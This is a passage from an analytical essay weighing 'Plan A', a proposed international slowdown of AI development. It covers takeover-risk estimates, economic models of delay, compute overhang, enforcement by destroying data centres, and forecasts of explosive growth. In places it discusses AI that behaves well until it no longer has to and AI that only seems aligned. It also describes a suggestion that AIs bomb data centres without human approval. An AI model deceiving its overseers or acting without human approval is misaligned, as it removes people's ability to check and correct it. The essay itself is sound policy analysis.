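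His co-author Ryan Greenblatt has published estimates that are further apart. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under its most cautious plan and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort at safety. The letters of these plans don't correspond to those in the scenario. These estimates would justify a ten-year delay even at a cost of 13% a year, but 75% is probably too high for a race in which companies make some effort at safety.

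The yearly loss, *d*, is harder to estimate. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live and cares only about those years. If life before superintelligence were worth nothing compared with life after it, they would lose a quarter of the total value by waiting ten years, which works out at 2.9% a year. If the ten years of waiting were half as good as the years afterwards, the loss would be 1.3% a year. If they were four-fifths as good, it would be 0.5%.

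This is why growth during the delay is important to the argument. At Kokotajlo's 50%, this person should accept the delay even if the years of waiting were worthless. At 20%, they should accept it only if those years were at least about three-quarters as good as what comes later. A slowdown might meet that condition if people were already getting rich and diseases were disappearing, but it would not if nothing improved. Plan A's economic forecast, which many readers dispute, therefore matters most for people who are only moderately worried about AI. It matters little to people who care a great deal about future generations, because ten years is a tiny part of the future they have in mind.

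### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off before Plan A existed. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when a society should stop using AI that makes it richer but might destroy it.

In Jones's simplest case, AI raises income by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Continuing for another year is worthwhile as long as people value the extra growth more than avoiding the extra danger. As they get richer, they value being alive more highly compared with having more to spend. With these figures, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption today.

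How soon people get from six to ten depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income fades. A common assumption, called log utility, is that each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. If so, people should carry on for 40 years, until they are about 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. But if the benefit fades faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1, in economists' terms), they should stop after about four and a half years under the same rule. By then they would be only 57% richer and would have faced about a 4% risk of extinction.

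The wide gap between these answers is a reason not to trust any single figure, including the thresholds in the table. It also shows that the prospect of vast wealth doesn't automatically justify taking large risks, since people who are already comfortable may gain little from becoming 55 times richer.

Jones's basic model doesn't test Plan A directly, because growth and danger come together in it and stopping ends both. Plan A is meant to separate them by using AI capable enough to produce growth but not to take over, while researchers reduce the danger of the next step. Tom Houlden came closer to testing this in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper that allows society to pause. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had made it settle for solutions that were best only among nearby options. With the error corrected, some pause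 is the best choice in certain cases where the original code had missed it.

Jones later turned from whether to stop to how much to spend on safety. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If the danger from AI is at least that large, a similar sacrifice looks reasonable. A 4% loss is far smaller than the losses that would be acceptable, according to the table, at Kokotajlo's level of risk.

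### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The most direct challenge to a long delay comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many of these worries famous. Kokotajlo likened even Plan A to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects that comparison for developing superintelligence, which he likens to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary human mortality, which superintelligence might prevent.

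His simplest model compares building superintelligence with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could raise that to about 1,400 years, launching it would increase their life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing them all, because 3% of 1,400 is slightly more than 40. He doesn't call such a risk acceptable, and his more complex models account for progress in safety and the falling value of extra years.

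Plan A would build superintelligence later instead of never, so the 97% figure is not an argument against it. The relevant loss is the people who would die during the wait. About 60 million people die each year out of some eight billion, or roughly 0.75%. If those deaths were the only loss from waiting, and Plan A carried Kokotajlo's 15% risk, a ten-year delay would be worth it whenever racing carried a risk above about 21%. This calculation assumes that medicine doesn't improve during those ten years, but Plan A's expert-level AIs are supposed to be curing diseases by the mid-2030s. If they did, fewer people would die during the wait, and the case for racing would be weaker.

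Bostrom's conclusion partly resembles Plan A. For many of the values he tried, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Plan A also pauses after AI has become very capable, but its pause could last for years, and it slows development before then too. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. He also finds that giving extra weight to the people who are worst off favours moving sooner.

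All this depends on what Bostrom calls a person-affecting stance, which counts only people who already exist. In the version he posted for discussion, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that he left out the view that aims to minimise risk to humanity as a whole, and that a final judgement would have to include it. A critic in the comments predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor as general support for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thought it worth examining as one part of a fuller view.

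In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and writes that the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. He is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom set out to consider, and he would prefer to wait. He and Bostrom disagree partly about ethics, but anyone who thinks the race is likely to kill them within seven years will reject it on selfish grounds too.

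### If superintelligence is not near

The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to begin. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who don't. He objects to the scenario's assumptions about AI's power as much as to its dates. A very clever AI that arrived in 2030 but could neither take over the world nor transform the economy would undermine Plan A as much as if no such AI ever arrived.

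Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is undecided about Plan A. He would side with its critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology. If he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, he would be closer to its supporters, because he thinks the plan is naive "but every other option is naive squared". He isn't confident of either. He also notices that critics who call the plan a threat to freedom rarely seem to fear that superintelligence itself could concentrate power.

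Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that carrying out Plan A would be "a very large mistake" if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. He concedes more than Alexander, who wrote that if AI brings only a few impressive gadgets in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that it would matter, because a slowdown would delay those inventions for no reason. One reader pointed out that if governments had halted AI ten years ago, biologists would not have AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Another replied that a deal could leave specialised tools like AlphaFold alone. A third thought the main harm would be a few more years of problems that people already put up with, but admitted that heavy-handed raids on suspected data centres could add to it.

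For someone as uncertain as Buterin, whether to slow down depends on the odds that superintelligence is near. Suppose that slowing down does four times as much good if superintelligence is near as it does harm if it isn't. Slowing down is then worthwhile if the chance that superintelligence is near is above one in five. If the good and the harm are equal, the chance has to be above one in two. Mowshowitz doesn't think the ratio of good to harm is obviously high, because the restrictions would do real harm in either case.

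Buterin suggests that the two sides settle in advance which events would count as proof, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them happened. A sceptical reader of Astral Codex Ten made a similar offer, with thresholds of 10% annual growth and 20% unemployment caused by AI. The reader argued that people who expect an explosion should accept, because they think at least one of these is bound to happen.

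Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would keep it, given how many supposed red lines people have already crossed. Timing is another problem. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first instead of last. If he is right, an intelligence explosion could begin while growth and unemployment still looked fairly normal, and the warning would come too late. Triggers based on what AIs can do inside the companies would give earlier warning, though sceptics might find them less convincing.

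### Whether markets already reward alignment

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok has an objection to pausing that would apply even if superintelligence were close. "Alignment and control are very useful properties for products to have," he wrote, so he expects companies to keep improving them without being told to. As evidence, he says models have become safer as they have become more capable. Anthropic built Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in 2026, and he asks what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 about making it safe. He also thinks governments shouldn't override property rights on a large scale without a clear idea of both the dangers and the solutions.

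His question about 2023 is a good argument against pausing early. It is weaker against Plan A, which Larsen told him would stop only once AI reaches the level of top experts. Researchers would then be studying systems much closer to the ones they feared, and those systems would help with the research.

The point about markets is also partly right, since a company whose AI ignores instructions will lose customers. But buyers can only reward alignment they can see, and Kokotajlo mainly fears an AI that behaves well until it no longer has to. Companies already have a commercial reason to remove the faulty training exercises he described, yet they haven't done so thoroughly because being first pays better.

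Mowshowitz replies that the absence of a market incentive is a poor sign that something is unimportant, especially when one can explain why the incentive is missing. In this case, a company that takes a risk to stay ahead keeps the profit if all goes well, while the whole world shares the loss if it doesn't. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against a seizure of power, because an AI that faithfully obeys its owner is a good product even though it is also what a would-be dictator needs.

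Tabarrok's argument gives a reason to think racing is safer than Kokotajlo believes. But to overturn the case for a ten-year delay, market pressure would have to lower the risk of racing to nearly the 15% Kokotajlo expects under Plan A, or to the low twenties if people kept dying at present rates during the wait. Tabarrok doesn't estimate in his comments how far market pressure would lower the risk.

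## How much slowing the plan involves

The losses from a delay depend on what has to stop during it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A is a pause in one sense but "very much not a pause" in another, because AI would keep transforming the world throughout the 2030s.

### What stops and what continues

As Alexander describes it on Astral Codex Ten, the deal stops intelligence explosions and any AI above a shared ceiling, which both governments raise together, at the same rate. Below the ceiling, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training AIs and selling them to businesses, and people everywhere can use the results.

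Under Plan A, the signatories can forbid companies to use an algorithm that looks too dangerous, as Tom Davidson explains in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research nonprofit Forethought. AI therefore improves mainly because companies train it on more chips.

The world would keep making those chips, and in the first years of the slowdown its stock of AI compute would grow faster than it does today. Davidson quotes figures from one of the scenario's supplements in which the stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the stock now doubles every seven months, which is a little more than threefold a year.

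| Period | AI development | Use of AI and supply of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Both countries stop training new AIs for about six months | Existing AIs stay in use |
| 2030 to the mid-2030s | Governments raise the ceiling together | Businesses adopt each new generation; compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033 |
| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | AI stays at the level of top experts | AIs and robots multiply; compute grows by 1.3 to 2 times a year |
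| From about 2040 | Development continues to superintelligence | Superintelligence enters use |

Plan A is nothing like degrowth in the economic sense. The world would build more computers, robots and AIs every year. Governments would cap growth once it became very fast, but the cap would be far above any rate a large economy has reached. The plan is a little closer to degrowth in the looser sense, since governments would hold back the most capable systems for years and forbid companies to use some of their own discoveries.

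### Where the ten years go

The plan slows AI for longer than the pause of a couple of years that Albergotti described. Larsen's reply to Tabarrok gave the order of events but no dates, which Kokotajlo supplied in his interview with 80,000 Hours. AI improves slowly for several years until it reaches the level of top experts in the mid-2030s, and the governments then impose what he calls "a complete halt" on further gains in capability.

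That halt lasts about five years. Larsen links to a part of the scenario about living through it, called "Five centuries in five years". Albergotti's figure is less than half of this. Alexander writes that people would spend about ten years using the expert-level AIs to solve alignment, which is too long because it would take them to the mid-2040s and his own date is 2040. So the ten-year delay consists of roughly five years of slower progress followed by five years of none.

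The shorter halt in 2029 could also last longer than it does in the story. There, training resumes in January 2030 because the governments quickly become confident that they can deal with the risk of someone stealing an AI's weights. Larsen writes that the plan doesn't depend on this date, and that if the governments clearly weren't confident, they could stay paused until they were.

### Why the authors would not wait much longer

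AI 2040: Plan A argues for slowing AI for one decade rather than three, mainly because the deal is unlikely to last. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites as precedents the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades until New START expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. He concludes that governments should get what they want out of the deal within a decade or two. But the durations of his two examples differ by more than a factor of ten, so they support the worry that the deal won't last much better than they support any particular deadline.

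The roughly 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss also limit how much the plan can slow AI, because a secret project could use them. Larsen's rule of thumb is that an intelligence explosion goes about six times slower with a tenth of the compute. By that rule, an explosion that would take one year with all of a country's chips would take about 26 years with 1.5% of them. Larsen's range of uncertainty, from 3.5 to 8 times slower, gives 10 to 44 years. The lower end is probably nearer the truth, because no single company in a race would have all the country's chips either, and the secret project could read everything the legal ones published. That agrees with the authors' estimate of somewhat more than a decade. Larsen says members of his team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very unsure.

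The third limit is technical progress, which might one day let someone train a dangerous AI with the equipment of a university laboratory. Alexander thinks governments could slow this progress with little sacrifice, but that stopping it might require measures that look authoritarian or a general slowdown of economic progress. He would rather finish the work before such measures are needed. This is the clearest case in which the plan's supporters consider degrowth as a safety measure and reject it in favor of a shorter delay.

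Alexander adds that superintelligence might reduce some dangers, a consideration left out of the main text. He lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling birth rates, failing political systems and "mirror life" (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which natural defences might not recognise). He isn't very worried about these dangers over five years, and he thinks this consideration alone would allow a slightly longer delay than the other three.

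These limits weaken Kokotajlo's assurance that governments can keep extending the pause if nobody has solved alignment. The plan would allow extensions, but the treaty might collapse or the hidden project might succeed in the meantime. Alexander expects waiting to become much safer once aligned AIs have the final say over nuclear weapons, because most of the dangers of delay come from people behaving badly. But governments would not have aligned AIs if they were extending the pause because alignment was still unsolved.

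### The chips that accumulate

AI researchers use the term compute overhang for the stock of chips that would speed up a race if the deal collapsed. Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures of dry tinder to study the fire.

Davidson estimates in the Forethought piece that compute will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion *k* times faster, then 100 times the compute makes it *k*² times faster and 10,000 times makes it *k*⁴ times faster. Davidson takes *k* to be about 5, so an explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. The next table applies this method to Larsen's best guess for *k*, which is 6, and to his range of 3.5 to 8, for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

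| Speed-up from ten times the compute (*k*) | Length of the explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The right-hand column is too extreme to take literally. In a comment on the version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* posted to the LessWrong forum, a reader pointed out that some research steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take time however many chips one has. To fit a year's progress into a day, researchers would have to get around almost every such bottleneck at once, with no chance to test whether their solutions worked. The table also extrapolates from an estimate about tenfold changes in compute to a ten-thousandfold change. Still, Davidson's argument doesn't depend on an explosion that lasts hours, because even a month would leave governments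 very little time to notice, agree on what was happening and respond.

Software would accumulate too, since companies have to publish the algorithms they are forbidden to use, and anyone who cheated could use them all almost immediately. Because Plan A spreads AI widely, the number of companies and countries able to cheat would grow each year. Davidson fears that this would make the pause unstable, since a government that suspected a rival of planning a secret intelligence explosion would be tempted to start one first.

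How much this counts against the plan depends on how dangerous the race already is. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. The added danger matters more when the existing risk is lower. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds and 90% if it collapses into a much faster race. If racing now carries a 50% risk, the deal reduces the risk as long as its chance of collapse is below 53%. If racing now carries a 10% risk, the chance of collapse has to be below 6%. People who are only moderately worried about AI therefore have the most reason to worry about the overhang, and they already had a weaker case for a long delay.

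### Whether anyone would destroy the machines

The authors knew about this problem before publication, partly because Davidson raised it in comments on a draft. AI 2040: Plan A answers it with reversible progress, the plan to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. Kill switches would stop the chips from working unless the rival country kept sending encrypted "continue" messages.

Davidson doubts that this would work. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the explosion might already be over, or the cheat might have copied its new AI to a safe place. A country planning to cheat could disable the shutdown devices in advance and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Adding more countries makes it harder. Some European data centres would presumably have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so the United States would depend on China to destroy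 the latter.

He is most concerned that a government able to destroy the machines would decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to strike back. Under Plan A, the same caution would protect a government that cheated. If the United States cheated, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would lose its own and fall further behind. In the scenario's figures for 2040, which Forethought quotes, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If both lost the new machines and fell back on older chips kept in storage, the split would be 80% to 8%.

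A country would have to destroy its rival's chip factories and billions of robots as well as its data centres, because the rival could otherwise quickly rebuild. By then, the factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its products, and he expects far stronger resistance to this destruction.

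His objection is serious for anyone who likes Plan A because it promises wealth. The richer the two countries become during the slowdown, the more they would lose by carrying out the threat meant to enforce it, and the less believable the threat becomes. Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AIs to bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That might make the threat believable again, but it would mean trusting AIs with such a big decision while people were still working out whether they could trust them at all.

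Davidson would prefer to begin the other way round, by banning new AI chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Fewer chips would then accumulate that could later fuel rapid AI progress. But developers who were short of chips might turn to smaller models that reason in neuralese, and new algorithms reach hidden projects more easily than chips do. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he points out that governments could start with software and add chips later, while they would find it very hard to give up chips they had already built.

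Mowshowitz lists the overhang among the objections the authors had already answered, citing mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson doubts that part, so the matter remains unsettled. Larsen conceded more the day after the launch, when he invited someone to write a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms and said it would be easier to enforce than his own.

Such a version would probably give up much of the boom. Kokotajlo expects rapid growth because the number of AI workers can rise as fast as factories produce chips and robots. With a fixed supply of chips, better algorithms could still let more AIs run on each one, but the workforce couldn't grow as quickly. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall and thinks its benefits for alignment may outweigh the danger. His other large worry is that the plan would let China almost catch up, making it more likely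 to win if the race resumed.

### Plan S and AI frozen at today's level

Plan S, the shutdown, would avoid adding to the overhang if governments also limited chips, but not every version of the plan includes such limits. Larsen's definition says the halt should last at least a few years, but supporters disagree about when it should end. Some would wait for progress in alignment, and others for reliable lie detectors, ways to make people more intelligent, or ways to copy human minds onto computers.

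Soares, who favours Plan S, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But he expects alignment research to show that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he doubts that people would listen. In the comments Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares hopes that Plan A might at least produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S. He thinks humanity could take that "off-ramp" and survive with unusual competence and luck.

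Kokotajlo called it "entirely reasonable" to doubt that people would be confident in alignment by the end of the 2030s. As he understands it, Soares's institute expects an earlier failure, in which officials approve AIs that only seem aligned before AI reaches the level of top experts. He also conceded to 80,000 Hours that Plan S has the real advantage of sparing people most of the social upheaval, but he fears that a new president might abandon the shutdown. Mowshowitz also thinks slower would be better if it were possible, and that the question is what governments can achieve.

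Economic change could continue even under a shutdown. In the Kokotajlo group's version of Plan S, companies can keep running existing AIs and building data centres to serve them. Kokotajlo guesses that if AI had stopped improving in July 2026, the next 20 years would still have brought a transformation comparable to the internet. He argues that businesses have hardly begun to explore what present models can do, and would keep building software and whole new companies around them.

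He offered this as a guess and gave no calculation. If he is right, it weakens the charge of degrowth against Plan S as well as Plan A. But Plan A forecasts a much larger change than the internet, which altered how people work, shop and talk to each other without making any large economy grow by 50% a year. Kokotajlo thinks many people find such growth far-fetched because they picture only today's AI in wider use. By his account, freezing AI would still allow a good deal of progress, but not the boom that Alexander offers accelerationists.

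### A slower handover

Richard Ngo would accept more AI progress than Soares would, but he wants people to hand power to AIs more slowly than they do in the scenario. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Ngo also advised the authors to remove the dates, because readers would focus on 2040 and neglect the details. Mowshowitz replies that a story like this needs dates, and that critics would have complained first about their absence if they had been left out.

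Kokotajlo's own expectations partly support Ngo. He told 80,000 Hours that developers would probably have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to restart some training with a different design. The scenario includes only one long halt, and each additional stop would delay the handover.

Larsen also lists a variant, similar to one of Ngo's suggestions, in which the United States starts by regulating its own companies strictly enough to make an AI takeover unlikely. He thinks this would require a long slowdown. Other countries might then do the same, and if they didn't, the United States could move to Plan A. By his interview in late July, Kokotajlo had come to favor regulating at home first and then inviting China to do the same. He argued that Chinese companies depend so heavily on American advances that slowing American companies would slow them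 too.

### What the group has asked for since July

By the end of 2026, the AI Futures Project was calling for AI research to slow down much sooner. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed capping the share of compute that AI companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think that delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to arrange Plan A or Plan S.

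Plan A would slow research without reducing the amount of AI available to the public. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for research on new capabilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Customers would get more use out of existing AI but wait longer for the next model.

A stronger demand followed on 1 December, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. Lifland argued that the American government should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S, and that if China insisted on racing, American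 companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Since Larsen's exchange with Tabarrok in July, the group has added a pause at the start of the plan, and it treats a complete shutdown as an acceptable result of the talks. Alexander, who doesn't speak for the group, was also thinking in longer periods by the autumn. In July he had wanted governments to finish with the deal in one or two decades. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which argues against companies stopping on their own with no plan for what follows, describes Plans A and S together as a global pause "hopefully lasting decades".

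Under Lifland's proposal, companies could presumably keep selling the models they already had, so the gradual transformation Kokotajlo expects from existing AI could continue. Work towards the top-expert AI that drives the boom in Plan A would stop until the negotiations succeeded or failed.

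## The economic growth the scenario forecasts

In Plan A, the economic boom begins in the early 2030s. By 2032–33 the economy is growing by about 85% a year, according to 80,000 Hours, and would grow faster if governments allowed it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review posted to the LessWrong forum, reports that American growth then stays a little above 80% a year until 2039. For comparison, China's economy grew by about 15% a year at its fastest.

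An economy growing by 85% a year doubles in about 13 and a half months. At 4.5% a year, which is roughly what two of the forecast's critics think reasonable, doubling takes about 16 years. A footnote in the scenario puts the rise in world output during the 2030s at roughly 200-fold, or an average of 70% a year. (The footnote actually read "200x orders of magnitude", which a reader pointed out as a probable typo in a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post.)

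### How machines could replace the missing workers

Ordinary growth is slow largely because companies can build more machines but not more workers. In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software) and *L* is labour. If a country doubles its capital while its workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because there are too few workers to make full use of the new capital. If the workforce doubles too, output doubles.

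With AI near the level of top experts, a firm that needed another engineer could run another copy of an AI, and one that needed another bricklayer could buy a robot. 80,000 Hours describes the AIs of the mid-2030s as like people, but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. These AIs and robots would also build chip factories, power stations and robot factories, so each round of construction would increase the workforce for the next.

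How fast this loop runs depends on how quickly the machines pay for themselves. If machines did all the work, the growth rate would be roughly

*g* = *s* × (*Y*/*K*) − *δ*

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *Y*/*K* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year. American capital is worth about three years of output today, so *Y*/*K* is about a third. Suppose the country reinvested half its output and a tenth of its capital wore out each year. At today's ratio, growth would be just under 7%. To reach 85%, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.90 a year, nearly six times as much as now. So automation alone doesn't give the scenario's figure. The robots and chips must also be cheap and productive enough to earn back their cost in about six months.

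Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks growth close to the scenario's forecast is realistic. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Industry might manage this when the whole economy can't, partly because much of today's capital is housing, which doesn't produce more machines. Binder's estimate isn't an entirely independent check on the scenario, because Larsen had already called a series by Binder the best analysis he knew of how fast robots could multiply.

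Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a longer sequence in which AIs first direct human workers and make them more productive, then robots replace the workers, and eventually very small machines build things almost atom by atom. By the end, the available physical labour could double in days or weeks. Growth in Plan A stays far slower than this because governments limit it.

The boom also doesn't depend on AIs improving themselves, which the deal restricts. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic research and finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, since machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This helps Plan A's case, because it means governments could forbid an intelligence explosion and still have rapid economic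 growth.

### The authors' model and its robots

The AI Futures Project explains its reasoning in a supplement, *Economics of Plan A*, with two companions on compute and growth. The day after the launch, Larsen called the model "relatively scrappy", noted that none of the authors are economists, and said he was confident that someone with more time or expertise could do much better. He is more confident about the general direction, and expects growth "much more extreme" than the scenario forecasts if governments fail to regulate the intelligence explosion or the industrial explosion.

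In the scenario, the United States has a limit of 80 million robots in 2032, along with computing power equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies are desperate for more, so the country presumably has about as many robots as the limit allows, or one for every two Americans who work today. The forecast for chips is less surprising than the one for robots, since the world's stock of AI compute is already growing more than threefold a year.

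Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. To accumulate 80 million by the end of 2032, production would have to grow about 3.2-fold every year, even if no robots wore out and all of them went to the United States. Including robots of other shapes would make the target easier to reach, but Epoch AI finds that robot production across all types doubles only about every three years.

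Most robot parts are not in short supply. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a type of gearbox that robots need in their joints. Current suppliers could make enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Epoch AI expects that number to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but finds that output can't grow much faster than it does now until new factories open.

AI could presumably help to design and run those factories. But in the scenario, growth reaches 85% in 2032–33, before AI reaches the level of top experts in the mid-2030s. The scenario therefore requires AI that is less capable than the best people to have already transformed manufacturing. A boom that started three or four years later would be easier to believe, and it would still come before superintelligence.

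The LessWrong reviewer, who largely endorses the plan, also thinks the growth figures are high. He guesses growth of 30 to 60% a year under weaker restrictions than AI 2040 recommends. The writer Andy Masley, who read an early draft, is agnostic about how well AI can replace people. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says he was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions once he had granted the assumptions. That fits the formula above, in which extreme growth follows easily if machines can do everything and are cheap to make. Most of the argument is about whether machines will meet those two conditions.

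### Why governments would cap the boom

Growth at these rates becomes dangerous if one country's economy grows much faster than another's. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years and "could easily crush its rival".

The American economy would multiply by 2.5 each year and the Chinese one by 2, so the ratio between them would grow by 25% a year, or about 9.3-fold in a decade. At ordinary rates, a country that grows by 3% a year for a decade ends up only about 10% ahead of one that started at the same size and grows by 2%. In a very fast boom, a government that expected to fall behind would have only a few years to catch up. It might prefer to break the deal or start a war while it still could, in which case slowing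 AI research would have replaced the AI race with a race for economic growth.

In the scenario, governments respond by limiting growth to one doubling a year through what 80,000 Hours calls a "compute cap-and-trade" system. Governments issue a fixed number of permits, which companies trade, so the machines go to whoever can make the most money from them. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage of the scenario that gives the limit as fourfold growth a year, but that limit applies to the production of robots and compute. Output can grow more slowly than the number of machines because it also depends on land, energy and buildings.

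In the scenario, a permit for one robot costs about $200,000 by 2032, though the reviewer would expect a higher price. A company would buy a permit at $200,000 only if it expected the robot to earn far more than it cost to build.

Governments also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors from all the participating countries can watch it. The zones are partly meant to stop people from using new medical technology to make biological weapons. Alexander adds that they would also mean nobody has to live beside a 200-storey factory.

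A limit on growth keeps two countries level only if both can grow that fast. If the United States grew by the permitted 100% a year and China by 70%, the American economy would still gain a fivefold lead in ten years. How governments divided the permits would therefore matter at least as much as how many they issued. The LessWrong reviewer expects the division to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. He thinks a limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on the number of robots each country already had.

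Robots are also hard to count. Regulators can compare two chips by how many calculations they do each second, but Larsen admits that robots have no natural equivalent of this measure. A warehouse arm, a driverless lorry and a humanoid do different work at very different speeds, and companies would have an incentive to build machines that did as much as possible while counting as one robot. Larsen asks other researchers to find a workable measure or suggest a way of limiting growth without one. The reviewer would leave robots out of the original deal and add them a year or two later.

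### What economists expect instead

The most useful criticism of the forecast comes from *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) by the economists Moll and Imas, who describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that this isn't a precise forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

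They advise thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make Americans twice as rich in 15 years, which may already feel like a bold forecast. Growth of 16.6% would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This makes a forecast of 85% look even stranger, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from an economy in which people do most of the work.

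Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows an explosion. They even show that an ordinary undergraduate model produces one with innocent-looking numbers, for much the same reason as the formula above. They object that such models need five assumptions to hold at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI has automated.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
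- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

They have also bet that annual American growth per person will stay below 15% through 2033. In Plan A, the economy grows by 85% before then, and Larsen expects even faster growth without the deal. The economic view behind Plan A can therefore be tested fairly clearly within seven years, even if nobody ever tries the plan itself.

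The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a more formal model in the same month, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the model, AI automates a growing share of office and other mental work between 2026 and 2030, while the workers it displaces look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Growth stays in single digits in the "substantial" scenario too, as Moll and Imas note, and reaches double digits only in the "extreme" one. The model stops in 2030, before Plan A's boom has properly begun, so it reveals little about robots that build robots. Its results do suggest that fast growth could start with mental work alone, if automation were extreme enough.

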